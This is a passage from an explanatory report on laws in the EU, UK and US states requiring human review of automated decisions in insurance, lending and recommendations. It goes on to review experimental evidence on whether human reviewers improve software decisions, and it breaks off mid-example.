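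All platforms under the Act must label advertisements, and they may not target them using profiling based on users' health or other especially sensitive data. They also may not show advertisements based on profiling to users they know with reasonable certainty to be children. A separate consumer law requires sellers to tell buyers when software has personalized a price. The law does not require the platform to put the best-value kettle first, so these rules could help the customer who overpays by $15 only if the customer reads the explanation or changes the ranking.

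A 2019 EU regulation gives merchants some protection too, by requiring marketplaces to tell them the main factors that determine their ranking. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would repeal most of the regulation, but the Council of the EU planned in April to keep the ranking rule indefinitely.

The Digital Services Act does require a marketplace to involve people in handling some sellers' complaints. If a platform removes a seller's listing because it breaks the law or the platform's terms, the seller can complain, and qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint. The platform may not decide it by automated means alone. An ordinary fall in the rankings gives the seller no such right, even though a move to page 20 may lose the seller as many sales as a removal.

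### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since changed its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Firms may now make most significant decisions by software alone if they offer safeguards. They no longer need to show that automation is necessary for a contract, that a law authorizes it or that the person consented, though they still need a lawful basis for using the personal data.

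The British safeguards resemble the EU's. A firm must give people information about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A British home insurer could therefore let software refuse a claim for water damage, as long as the claimant could reach someone able to reconsider the refusal. A French insurer could do this only if a legal exception allowed it.

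The old restrictions largely remain for health data and other especially sensitive information. A firm can use such data in a significant, fully automated decision if the person explicitly consents. Otherwise, the decision must be necessary for a contract, or required or authorized by law, and the use of the data must serve a substantial public interest. Under UK law, some insurance purposes can meet the public interest condition, so a health insurer may be able to automate refusals without consent, but it would have to prove more than a home insurer.

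The Act defines a fully automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. When firms judge whether involvement was meaningful, they must consider how far profiling determined the result. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, had already advised in its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* that reviewers should weigh the software's recommendation against all the available information, including relevant facts the software did not consider. Reviewers should also have the authority and competence to reject the recommendation. In 2026, the ICO consulted on further guidance on the new rules.

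As in the EU, the new articles require special safeguards for product recommendations only if their effects are significant. Financial Conduct Authority rules also require insurers to handle claims promptly and fairly and not to reject them unreasonably. Those rules apply whether software or a person refuses the claim.

Ministers can use regulations to specify when human involvement counts as meaningful. They could, for example, decide whether a brief check by a trained adjuster is enough. An insurer whose staff spend a minute or two on each refusal could then face different legal duties, even if its process stayed the same and Parliament passed no new Act.

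## Check whether American law requires a person

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 22. Whether an American firm must involve a person in a decision depends on the state, the industry and, in health insurance, who funds the plan. Most of the laws that require a person's involvement apply to health insurers, but a few states have begun to regulate important automated decisions more generally.

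Colorado law distinguishes between shops and insurers. *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027, covers insurance, "including underwriting, pricing, coverage, claims adjudication", but excludes "advertising, marketing, differentiated product recommendations, search, or content moderation".

### The decisions Colorado covers

The act regulates consequential decisions in seven fields: education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care and essential public services. It doesn't cover an online shop's shoe recommendations, because shoes are not in any of these fields and the act excludes product recommendations.

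The exclusion applies however much harm a recommendation does. Colorado excludes repeated advertisements for high-interest loans, which Article 22 can cover, and regulates only the lender's decision on the application.

The act covers software that decides alone and software whose output "materially influences" the decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A lender therefore cannot avoid the act just by having a loan officer make the final decision.

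The act also seems to cover fixed rules. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, note that software would qualify even if it only checked whether an answer fell within an acceptable range. The US Chamber of Commerce wants a narrower reading. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules* (Crenshaw, 2026), it asked the state to confirm that "if-then" cutoffs are not covered, arguing that such tools exercise no discretion. But a fixed rule can still refuse the wrong person. If a lender's records show an applicant's income as $5,200 instead of $52,000, a simple cutoff will reject the application just as a learned model would.

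The act also excludes fraud prevention. A bank customer whose application fails because software wrongly flags it as fraudulent may therefore have no right to a reviewer, even though a person with the right documents could easily correct the mistake.

### The exemption for insurers

The act names claims adjudication but exempts most insurers, treating them as compliant if they are subject to an older Colorado law on algorithms and outside consumer data. That law forbids unfair discrimination in insurance, including in claims, but does not give a claimant the right to a human reviewer.

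Health insurers have a second exemption. Most of the act does not apply to health insurers, most hospitals and other organizations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, except when they make employment decisions. They need only give patients a general notice that they use such technology, but they must disclose more when software helps decide who gets financial assistance.

If an insurer's software refuses a Denver homeowner's claim for a flooded kitchen, the homeowner cannot use the new act to demand that a person review the decision, even though the act defines the refusal as a consequential decision. The older law leaves out a few lines of insurance, such as title insurance. An insurer in one of those lines would have to explain the software's role after refusing a claim. In practice, the act matters most to lenders, landlords, employers and schools.

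### Meaningful human review in Colorado

For the firms it covers, the act requires human review only after an adverse decision, and only if the person asks for it. A lender may let software refuse an application as long as it can offer a human reviewer later.

The reviewer must have the authority to approve, change or override the decision and must be trained for the job. The act also requires the reviewer to consider the relevant primary evidence available, avoid defaulting to the software's output, and have enough information about the software to understand its limits and the main factors behind the result. These conditions require much more than a signature. A reviewer who saw only an applicant's score could not meet them, because the primary evidence is the application and the documents that came with it.

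Crenshaw argues that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with the authority to override the decision, and that the state's draft rules go too far. This reading leaves out the conditions about evidence and deference to the software, which separate meaningful review from nominal review.

The firm must offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". According to Byte Back (2026), a blog by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, the attorney general's first draft rules, from August 2026, listed factors to consider, including how large and reversible the harm is, the firm's size and capacity, and whether qualified reviewers are available. This resembles the earlier comparison between the cost of a review and the loss from an error, except that the firm must also count the applicant's loss.

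The August draft also presumed that review was commercially reasonable when a decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic human need, such as housing. SIFMA (2026), a securities industry trade group, asked the state to limit basic needs to food, shelter, clothing and medical care, and to make clear that lending was not included. These changes would make it easier for a lender to argue that a review costs too much, even when the loan would have paid for a home or an operation.

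### Colorado's rules on proving human judgment

The state adopted its rules on November 19, 2026, but they were not yet final in early December, according to the recruiting newsletter *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026). By Staney's account, the adopted text presumes that software influenced a decision if the software produced a score, ranking or recommendation about the person and the firm looked at that output before or while deciding. The firm can rebut the presumption with evidence that someone exercised independent judgment.

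In one example from the rules, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees an AI score for each. The rules presume that the score mattered, but the manager can probably show that it didn't with records of the samples and interviews. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else has no such defense.

Evidence that a person used independent judgment may include the time they had, their expertise, the other information they examined, and cases in which the firm did not follow the software. A loan officer who had 96 seconds for each file would struggle to show such judgment.

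The Chamber objected to an earlier version, from October, which presumed that the output had influenced any decision that agreed with it. Crenshaw called this a penalty for accuracy, because a careful reviewer and a good model will often reach the same answer. The objection is partly right, because agreement alone proves little. If a loan officer and a model each judge 95% of yes-or-no cases correctly, and their errors are independent, they agree about 90.5% of the time even if the officer never sees the score. But the presumption only makes the firm produce evidence, and the firm is much better placed than the applicant to know what its loan officer read.

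The privacy organization EPIC joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in urging the state to strengthen the rules instead.

If the act covers an adverse decision, Staney reports, the firm must explain it within 30 days. If the person then asks for human review, the firm must confirm the request within 10 days and complete the review within 45. Someone who asks on the day the explanation arrives could therefore wait 75 days from the original refusal. That may be tolerable for a credit card, but a landlord who rejected a tenant would probably have rented the apartment to someone else by then.

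AI may not assist in the review. This makes the reviewer less likely to repeat the software's mistake, but it also rules out useful help, such as a tool that finds the relevant page in a long application. Reviews will cost more as a result, which may affect when a firm can call them commercially reasonable.

### Enforcement in Colorado

Only the attorney general can enforce the act. If a firm denies someone a proper review, that person cannot sue under the act but keeps any existing rights, such as those under discrimination law. Until 2030, the attorney general must generally give a firm 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless the firm broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

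The attorney general may not have much capacity to investigate. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the fiscal year that ends in June 2027, assuming the act would require 0.4 of an additional employee. The department has also said it will at first concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw pointed out that this statement does not bind the department, and asked for a fixed delay of at least 12 months after the final rules.

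A court order has paused enforcement of the act. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, links the pause to a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI filed in April against the act's predecessor. According to Staney, the pause lasts until two weeks after the judge rules. The act still takes effect on January 1, so a firm that waits for the ruling may have only two weeks to find and train its reviewers.

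### California's choice between an opt-out and an appeal

California's rules on automated decisions, issued under the state's consumer privacy law, also apply from January 1, 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's act.

| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Lending, housing, education, employment and health care | Covered | Covered |
| Insurance | Covered, but most insurers are exempt | Not on the list |
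| Product recommendations | Expressly excluded | Not on the list |
| Software covered | Software that materially influences a decision | Software that decides without human involvement |
| What the person can get | Human review after an adverse decision, if commercially reasonable | An opt-out or a human appeal |
| Size of firm | Any | Only firms above certain thresholds |

The rules cover a firm if it has more than roughly $28 million in annual revenue, handles personal information on more than 100,000 consumers or households, or gets more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. The underlying privacy law also exempts much of the data that federal financial and health privacy laws protect, so many banks' loan decisions won't be covered even though lending is on the list.

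California's rules do not apply if a decision meets a three-part test for human involvement. A person must understand what the software's output means and how to use it, weigh it together with any other information relevant to the case, and have the power to decide the case or change the result based on that analysis.

Suppose a large landlord uses software to score rental applicants, and a manager reads each file and sometimes departs from the score. California's rules don't cover the decision, because of the manager's work. Colorado's act presumes that the score mattered, because the manager saw it, unless the landlord shows otherwise. If the manager signs whatever the software proposes, both states treat the decision as automated.

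Where California's rules do apply, people can generally opt out of the automated decision and have the firm use another process. But the firm does not have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result. Zweifel-Keegan also notes an exception for some software that assesses applicants for jobs or school places, if it works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate.

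Offering an appeal will often cost firms less than offering an opt-out. Suppose 10,000 people apply for an apartment or a loan and the software refuses 3,000 of them. If a tenth of all applicants opt out, a person must decide 1,000 cases, most of which the software would have approved. If a tenth of the 3,000 refused applicants appeal, a person must review only 300. The opt-out is usually better for applicants because a person decides the case before any harm occurs, while an appeal helps only those who contest the refusal.

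### Three kinds of state law on health insurance

Health insurance is the one area where many American laws require a person to be involved before a refusal takes effect. These laws mostly concern utilization review, and they differ in how much software may contribute to a refusal.

| What the law demands | Example | What software may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Software may not be the only basis for a refusal | Nebraska's LB 77 | Recommend a refusal that something else also supports |
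| A clinician must make the decision | California's SB 1120, Arizona's HB 2175 | Prepare the file and inform the clinician |
| Software may not make a refusal even in part | Texas's SB 815 | Approve requests and do administrative work |

The weakest rule, which Nebraska has applied since January 2026, bars an insurer from refusing care based solely on an algorithm. It doesn't specify how much else the insurer must consider. If software recommends refusing a back operation and a reviewer adds one sentence from the patient's record, the insurer could argue that it didn't rely on the algorithm alone.

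California's SB 1120, in force since 2025, reserves decisions about medical necessity for a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent to judge the clinical issues. Software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Any software an insurer uses in the process must use the patient's own history and circumstances, not solely data about a group. If most patients leave a nursing facility 14 days after a hip operation, that alone cannot justify ending one patient's stay on day 14.

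Even when a law specifies who must make a decision, clinicians may sign without reading. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, tries to prevent this. It requires an insurer's medical director to individually review any refusal based on medical necessity, exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. The final text does not single out AI, so it applies equally to recommendations from a language model, a decision tree or a contractor's nurse.

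But Arizona does not set a minimum time for each review. A medical director with 300 files to clear in a day could claim to have used independent judgment on all of them, and a regulator would need records of how long each file was open to disprove the claim.

Texas is stricter. SB 815, passed in 2025, bars organizations that carry out utilization review from using an automated decision system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly". The law's definition of such a system includes algorithms that suggest or recommend a conclusion, so for refusals it rules out what insurance regulators call augmentation as well as automation. It still allows the use of these systems for administrative support and fraud detection.

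The Texas rule should prevent some automation bias, because a doctor who never sees a recommended refusal cannot simply accept it. But software can influence the doctor without recommending anything. If it automatically approves every request that meets the criteria, the doctor knows that each remaining request did not. It is unclear whether this makes the software part of the refusal. An insurer could reduce this influence by also sending the doctor some requests that the software would have approved.

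All three approaches let insurers fully automate approvals, so they fit the division of labor that most health insurers already report. They probably cost insurers the most if those insurers had been letting software refuse care or giving clinicians too little time.

### Employer plans that pay their own claims

State insurance laws do not apply to every patient. Many large employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan. ERISA, the federal benefits law, generally prevents states from regulating these self-funded plans as insurance. Roughly two-thirds of American workers with health insurance from an employer are in self-funded plans.

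Two neighbors in Los Angeles could therefore carry cards from the same insurer and have different rights. If one buys a policy directly, SB 1120 requires a clinician to make any refusal on medical grounds, but the insurer could let software refuse the same operation for the other, who belongs to a self-funded plan, without breaking that law. The insurer may use one process for both because running two is expensive, but the neighbor in the self-funded plan cannot use SB 1120 to demand a clinician's decision.

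ERISA does require human judgment on appeal. If the refusal rests on medical judgment, federal rules require the plan to consult a health professional who has appropriate training, was not consulted on the original decision, and does not work under someone who was. The person who decides the appeal must also be new to the case and may not defer to the first decision. The law therefore guarantees human review only to the few patients who appeal.

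### Refusals on other grounds

Most of the state laws, like the industry's own pledge, do not cover refusals based on the terms of the plan. If the plan excludes fertility treatment, for instance, software is usually allowed to refuse a request for it without a clinician. This makes sense for a clear exclusion, because a doctor's training helps little in reading the contract.

Some exclusions require medical judgment. A plan may exclude cosmetic nose surgery but cover the same operation when a patient needs it to breathe properly. If software classes the operation as cosmetic, the insurer can say it applied the contract, while the patient will say it made a decision about medical need. An insurer that wants to comply should check whether the refusal required medical judgment, and not only look at the reason code on the denial letter.

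The same gap can affect payment after treatment. Software can refuse a bill because a form is incomplete, or change the billing code and pay a lower rate. The patient or the hospital loses money either way, even though the software may not be making a decision about medical necessity.

### Medicare Advantage

More than half of people on Medicare are covered by Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. Federal law overrides most state regulation of these plans, so the state laws above generally do not protect their members.

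Federal rules require a physician or another health professional with relevant expertise to review a request before a Medicare Advantage insurer refuses it wholly or partly on grounds of medical necessity. This applies whether a person or software proposed the refusal. Software therefore may not, by itself, approve 10 of the 20 therapy sessions a doctor requested and refuse the rest.

Since 2024, the rules have also required these insurers to consider the individual patient's medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. CMS explained that year that an insurer may use an algorithm to help with coverage decisions but may not end a patient's nursing care solely because the algorithm predicted a shorter stay. Several lawsuits over automated refusals concern predictions of this kind. CMS later proposed further protections specific to AI but left them out of the final rules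 it issued in April 2025.

Medicare Advantage members have a stronger right to a clinician's review than people in self-funded employer plans, who are entitled to one only on appeal. Neither group gets the protection Texas requires, since a Medicare Advantage insurer may still show its physician a recommendation to refuse.

### Home, auto and workers' compensation claims

American law much less often requires a person for claims on homes and cars. Most states forbid insurers from refusing a claim without a reasonable investigation and require them to explain refusals. An insurer that let software refuse fire claims based on a single photograph would risk breaking these laws, but it might comply if the software checked the policy, the cause of the fire and the repair estimates as thoroughly as an adjuster would.

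Licensing laws provide some indirect protection, because many states require people who adjust claims to hold a license, and these laws were written for human adjusters. Several states make an exception for insurance on phones and other portable electronics, where claims are small, numerous and similar. The exception lets a preprogrammed system settle these claims under a licensed person's supervision.

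Florida's HB 527, a bill for the 2026 session, proposed a much broader rule. A qualified human professional would have to make any decision to refuse a claim or part of one, after analyzing the facts and the policy independently of the software. The insurer would have to keep records of the review and name the professional in its letter to the claimant. The rule would cover a claim for the flooded kitchen as well as one for the back operation.

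It would also require an adjuster to confirm refusals that need no judgment, such as those on policies that lapsed long before the loss. The adjuster might still catch a payment that the insurer credited to the wrong account, but a legislature could allow automatic refusals in such cases and give the claimant a quick way to correct the record.

Workers' compensation, which pays for injuries at work, involves both factual decisions, such as whether an injury happened on the job, and medical ones, such as whether the worker needs surgery. California already allows only a licensed physician to refuse or change treatment under workers' compensation for lack of medical necessity. That rule does not require a physician to decide whether the injury happened at work.

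### What insurance regulators ask for instead

State regulators have focused more on how insurers manage their software than on who decides each claim. In December 2023, the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, and about half the states have since issued it in some form. In the bulletin, regulators tell insurers to maintain a written program for governing AI, test their systems and supervise the companies that supply them. They also remind insurers that existing laws on unfair trade and claims practices apply to decisions that AI makes or supports.

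The bulletin does not require a human in the loop. It treats the extent of human involvement in the final decision as one factor in a system's risk, along with the type of decision and the potential harm. An insurer can respond to a high risk by adding reviewers, testing the software more often, or limiting what the software decides.

Twelve states are testing questions that regulators can use to check these programs. The questions cover, among other things, details of the insurer's high-risk systems and the data behind them. The answers could show a regulator that an insurer relies on nominal review. The questions do not give a claimant a right to a reviewer, and a regulator who finds a problem would still have to act under the state's existing insurance laws.

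### Why credit law gives reasons but no reviewer

Under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. A vague reference to internal standards is not enough. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and tell the applicant about the right to dispute errors.

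Neither law requires a person to make or reconsider the decision. A lender may let software make every denial, as long as the notices are accurate and the decisions do not unlawfully discriminate. This helps explain how a company like Upstart can automate so much of its lending.

Stated reasons for a refusal can be more useful than a human reviewer when the software has the wrong facts. An applicant who learns that she was refused because of a missed payment can show that the payment arrived and apply again. Reasons are less useful when the facts are right but the model doesn't account for something important, such as a new job that starts next week.

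Colorado's act adds human review to this system. A lender can use its federal notice to meet the state's disclosure requirements if the notice contains everything Colorado requires, but doing so does not remove the applicant's right to ask for meaningful human review. A Colorado lender whose software refuses applications will therefore need people who can reconsider them, at least when that is commercially reasonable.

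### Federal attempts to override state laws

The federal government is trying to limit state regulation of AI. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that, according to Marmor and colleagues, criticized Colorado's earlier AI law as excessive and directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that conflict with the administration's policy. The Justice Department then joined a company's lawsuit against the Colorado law, on the company's side.

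An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Unless Congress overrides state law, the administration has to persuade a court that a state's law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. The Colorado case began as a challenge to a law that required firms to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by algorithms. The 2026 act dropped that duty and kept mainly disclosure, correction and human review, so some of the original arguments may no longer apply.

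State insurance laws are also better protected from federal override than general state AI laws. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal statute normally overrides a state law regulating insurance only if the statute specifically concerns insurance. A general federal AI law might displace Colorado's rules for landlords and lenders but leave in place the Texas ban on automated medical refusals. Congress could avoid this by mentioning insurance in the law.

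## Test whether reviewers improve decisions

A reviewer employed because the law requires one may not improve a firm's decisions. To find out whether review helps, the firm has to compare software deciding alone, a person deciding alone, and a person deciding with the software's help. All three should handle the same cases, or cases assigned at random, and the firm must know the right answers.

The table shows why all three are needed. Its figures come from an experiment that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) describe in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*. People either judged whether hotel reviews were fake or classified photographs of birds, with or without seeing a program's answer.

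| Task | Software alone | Person alone | Person with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% right | 55% right | 69% right |
| Classifying birds | 73% right | 81% right | 90% right |

On the hotel reviews, adding people lowered the software's accuracy from 73% to 69%, so a firm would have done better to use the software alone. On the birds, people and software together did better than either alone. A firm that only compared people with and without the software would miss this difference, because people did better with the software in both cases.

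### What counts as the right answer

Researchers use a different standard in each field, and each can mislead.

| Decision | Usual right answer | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | Whether the borrower repaid | Nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid |
| Insurance claim or treatment request | The judgment of a second panel of experts | The panel may share the reviewer's habits or lack the same document |
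| Recommendation | Whether the visitor clicked | A click can show curiosity, and the purchase may still be a bad one |

A harmful reviewer can look useful because lenders observe repayment only on the loans they grant. Suppose software approves 800 loans, of which 40 would default, a rate of 5%. A reviewer cancels 50 of them, including five that would have defaulted. The default rate falls to about 4.7%, but the lender also turns away 45 people who would have repaid. If a default costs $3,000 and a good loan earns $500, the reviewer saves the lender $15,000 but loses it $22,500. The lender's records show only the lower default rate. To measure the loss, the lender would have to grant a random sample of the canceled loans.

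Past decisions are a poor substitute for an expert panel. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examined 188 debt cases that a Los Angeles court had decided in the creditor's favor after the debtor failed to respond. It found that 4% had defects serious enough that the court should have refused judgment, and another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount. A test that treated the court's rulings as correct would have penalized software for finding these mistakes.

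Experts also disagree with each other. Worledge and colleagues had three trained law students mark each file against seven legal requirements and used the majority view. The students' agreement ranged from 88% to 100%, depending on the requirement.

### The pattern across 106 experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the scores' typical spread. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

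People working with software did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the software (g = −0.23). The second comparison matters more to a firm that is free to use either one alone.

The combination of people and software beat either alone when people outperformed the software (g = 0.46), but adding a person made the results worse when the software outperformed people (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the software. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the software's output, as a claims reviewer usually does.

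Losses mostly occurred in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as they do when approving or refusing a claim. Showing people an explanation or the software's confidence made no significant difference on average. But individual results varied enormously, so the average is a poor guide to any particular claims office.

These experiments are also old by the standards of AI. Software has improved a great deal since 2023, so it probably now outperforms people on more tasks. In the experiments, people tended to make the results worse on tasks where the software outperformed them.

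Newer work shows that people can still improve accuracy if their mistakes differ from the software's. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Combining diagnoses from people and AI models produced more accurate results than combining diagnoses from only people or only AI models. Pooling opinions is different from asking one person to approve an answer already on the screen.

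### Lenders who know something the software doesn't

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a field experiment with 428 companies that let business customers pay for goods later. The companies used a credit-scoring service whose neural network recommended how much credit to give each customer. About half of the companies, chosen at random, received a slider for raising or lowering the recommended amount. The instructions told them to use it if they had private information about the customer.

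Over the next two months, the share of credit that customers failed to pay on time fell 13% more among companies with the slider than among the others. Almost all the benefit came from privately held customers with no social media accounts. The slider made no measurable difference for customers about whom the software had more public information.

When several lenders were competing for the same customer, the slider made repayment less reliable, but the companies' total orders rose 68% more than in the control group. The lenders may have knowingly accepted more risk to win sales. If so, whether their judgment improved the decision depends on whether the company wanted safer loans or more business.

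Companies without the slider could also depart somewhat from the recommendation, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. It lasted only a few months, and the software dates from 2017. Costello also sat on the scoring company's advisory board. But the random assignment makes the main result much more convincing than one from comparing companies that had chosen their own methods.

The evidence for human judgment is weaker in consumer lending. *Rise of the Machines*, a randomized experiment in car loans, found that loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2% higher profits and had 6.8% lower default rates than loans underwritten by people. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans, but much worse on risky and complex ones.

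That is awkward for a firm that sends its hardest cases to people. Raghu and colleagues' study of eye photographs showed that dividing work this way can reduce errors, but only if people are better than the software at the cases they receive. The companies in Costello and colleagues' experiment traded with their customers regularly and could learn things that the software had no data on. A car-loan underwriter probably knows little beyond the application. The gap in the car-loan experiment was also wider where underwriters' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's.

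Some lenders have tried all three arrangements without a randomized trial. *The value of Man in AI and Man* (2026) describes a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, that relied on people until 2020, on software from 2021 to mid-2023, and on loan officers with AI after that. A simple comparison of these periods would be hard to interpret because the pandemic and the economy also affected which businesses repaid.

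### Reviewers and discrimination

European law relies partly on human oversight to prevent discrimination by software. To test whether it does, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany for their study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

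The researchers first had 528 other people play the applicants by adding up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for a job, and deciding how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned more if that applicant had performed well. Since every applicant had already done the tasks, the researchers also knew how the rejected ones had performed.

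About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two systems at the same low rate. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by following every recommendation, but those with AI earned no more than those without it.

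The reviewers ignored much of the software's useful advice, but its recommendations still changed whom they chose. Professionals working alone favored women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, while the generic AI led them to adopt its bias and discriminate against women and Italians.

Real loan officers have more at stake, and they have more to read than a short list of characteristics. But the experiment is strong evidence against assuming that professionals will correct a biased system just because they have been warned about it.

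### An editor against an algorithm

The best comparison for recommendations comes from *The Editor and the Algorithm* (2021), for which Claussen, Peukert and Sen worked with a large German news site for more than 20 weeks. Each time readers opened the homepage, they saw either the editor's order of articles, which was the same for everyone, or one that an algorithm personalized from the fourth article down.

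The algorithm raised clicks on the fourth article by about 4% on average, but the effect differed greatly between new and regular readers. The editor's choice got more clicks when the algorithm knew little about a reader, while the algorithm's choice got 18.5% more among readers with about 50 visits.

The editor also did better on days with surprising news. When a coding error cut off the algorithm's supply of new personal data for a week, its recommendations got fewer clicks than the editor's.

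In the published version, Peukert, Sen and Claussen (2024) calculate that the best mix of editor and algorithm could raise clicks by up to 13%. The site could use the editor's order for new readers and the algorithm's for regular readers. This is practical because the editor makes one decision for thousands of people.

Readers who received the algorithm's recommendations read about a narrower range of topics, and the range shrank further as they kept visiting. Clicks don't measure this effect. An online shop that tests its rankings only by clicks or sales could overlook a similar drawback, as well as the $15 that a customer overpays for a kettle.

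### Claims handlers and people with similar jobs

No published experiment of this kind seems to have tested private insurers' claims handlers or the clinicians who review treatment requests. This gap is serious because many American laws now depend on those clinicians.

Recent studies of insurance claims mostly test the software. *AI-Based Claims Handling*, a working paper on language models, reports nearly perfect assessments of simple claims and up to 94% accuracy on complex ones, often better than human benchmarks. CRA's *Beyond the binary* (2026) summarizes an audit of six models over more than 133,000 claim evaluations. The audit found that most gender disparities affected claimants who were non-binary or did not specify a gender. Neither result shows whether a reviewer would have caught the software's mistakes.

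The closest match is a trial with Colorado state employees who decide claims for unemployment benefits. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) gave some of them an AI system that suggested follow-up questions for the worker and the former employer. A quality team assessed the results on real past cases.

The staff liked the system, and its results were much better than the agency's historical record. But a control group without AI did just as well and about as quickly. If the agency had compared the new results only with its old ones, it would have credited the software with an improvement that probably came from the trial conditions. The AI may have made work more consistent across employees.

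The Los Angeles court cases provide the fullest comparison. The work is similar to claims review because it involves searching about 55 pages for evidence that a request meets fixed requirements. Debtors respond in only 6% of the court's debt collection cases, so a mistake is likely to stand unless the court finds it.

Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students and randomly gave some of them an AI assistant that recommended an answer on each requirement and quoted the evidence. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Averaged over the seven requirements, the results were:

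| Who decided | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|
| Students alone | 88% |
| Software alone | 93% |
| Students with software | 94% |

The assistant made the students more accurate and 26% faster, but most of the improvement came from the software. The students added only about one percentage point to what it achieved alone, which could be due to chance.

Average accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes people make. When students checked whether the creditor had asked for more than it originally claimed, their accuracy barely changed with the assistant, but the share of defective requests they caught rose from 61% to 94%. That improvement would matter a lot to the debtor, even though a few more mistakes on valid requests almost canceled it out in the average.

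The assistant used GPT-4.1, which newer models have long surpassed. A better model would probably leave fewer errors for a reviewer to fix. Court staff also have about four minutes per case, compared with the students' ten, so they might check the software less carefully.

### Measuring automation bias

To measure automation bias, researchers look only at cases where the software is wrong and compare people who saw its answer with people who didn't. Suppose the software gets 20 cases wrong. If reviewers who didn't see its answers get 15 of these cases right and reviewers who did get 11 right, seeing the wrong answers caused four extra mistakes.

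Worledge and colleagues made this comparison and found some overreliance across the requirements. The students still caught most of the assistant's errors, and they gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from its wrong ones.

Older studies found larger problems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which a risk score did not make people's decisions more accurate and sometimes widened racial disparities, because people anchored on the number. It also cites 2020 research in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI's wrong answer.

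People can also trust software too little, as the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment did. Their habits change too, and the same book cites a 2018 study of Kentucky judges who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but later drifted back toward their old decisions. A month-long trial could miss such a change.

### Do oversight rules make flawed software look safe?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that this evidence undermines many laws on human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. The policies can then make matters worse, because an agency can cite its human overseer to justify using a flawed system without fixing it. Green wants agencies to show, before they use an algorithm,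 that it suits the decision and that the planned oversight works.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), an earlier study of a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gives a more hopeful picture of reviewers. The hotline's call screeners decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, and software shows them a risk score. A technical fault had made the software show some wrong scores, which the researchers could compare with the scores it should have shown.

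The screeners did not know about the fault, yet they were less likely to follow the software when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they could notice when a score did not fit.

This is good evidence that trained staff can catch errors in real work, and Green's critics can fairly cite it. It does not show that they catch enough errors, or that reviewers elsewhere would do as well. A clinician who reads a patient's full record is in a similar position to the screeners, but a law that merely requires a clinician's signature also allows review by one who sees only a diagnosis code and a recommended refusal. Green's demand for evidence therefore still seems right, and the Allegheny study is an example of what an agency could provide.

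### A trial with 400 cases

A firm can collect some of this evidence itself. Suppose a home insurer randomly splits 400 claims into two groups of 200. Software alone decides the claims in one group. In the other, a reviewer sees the software's output and can change it.

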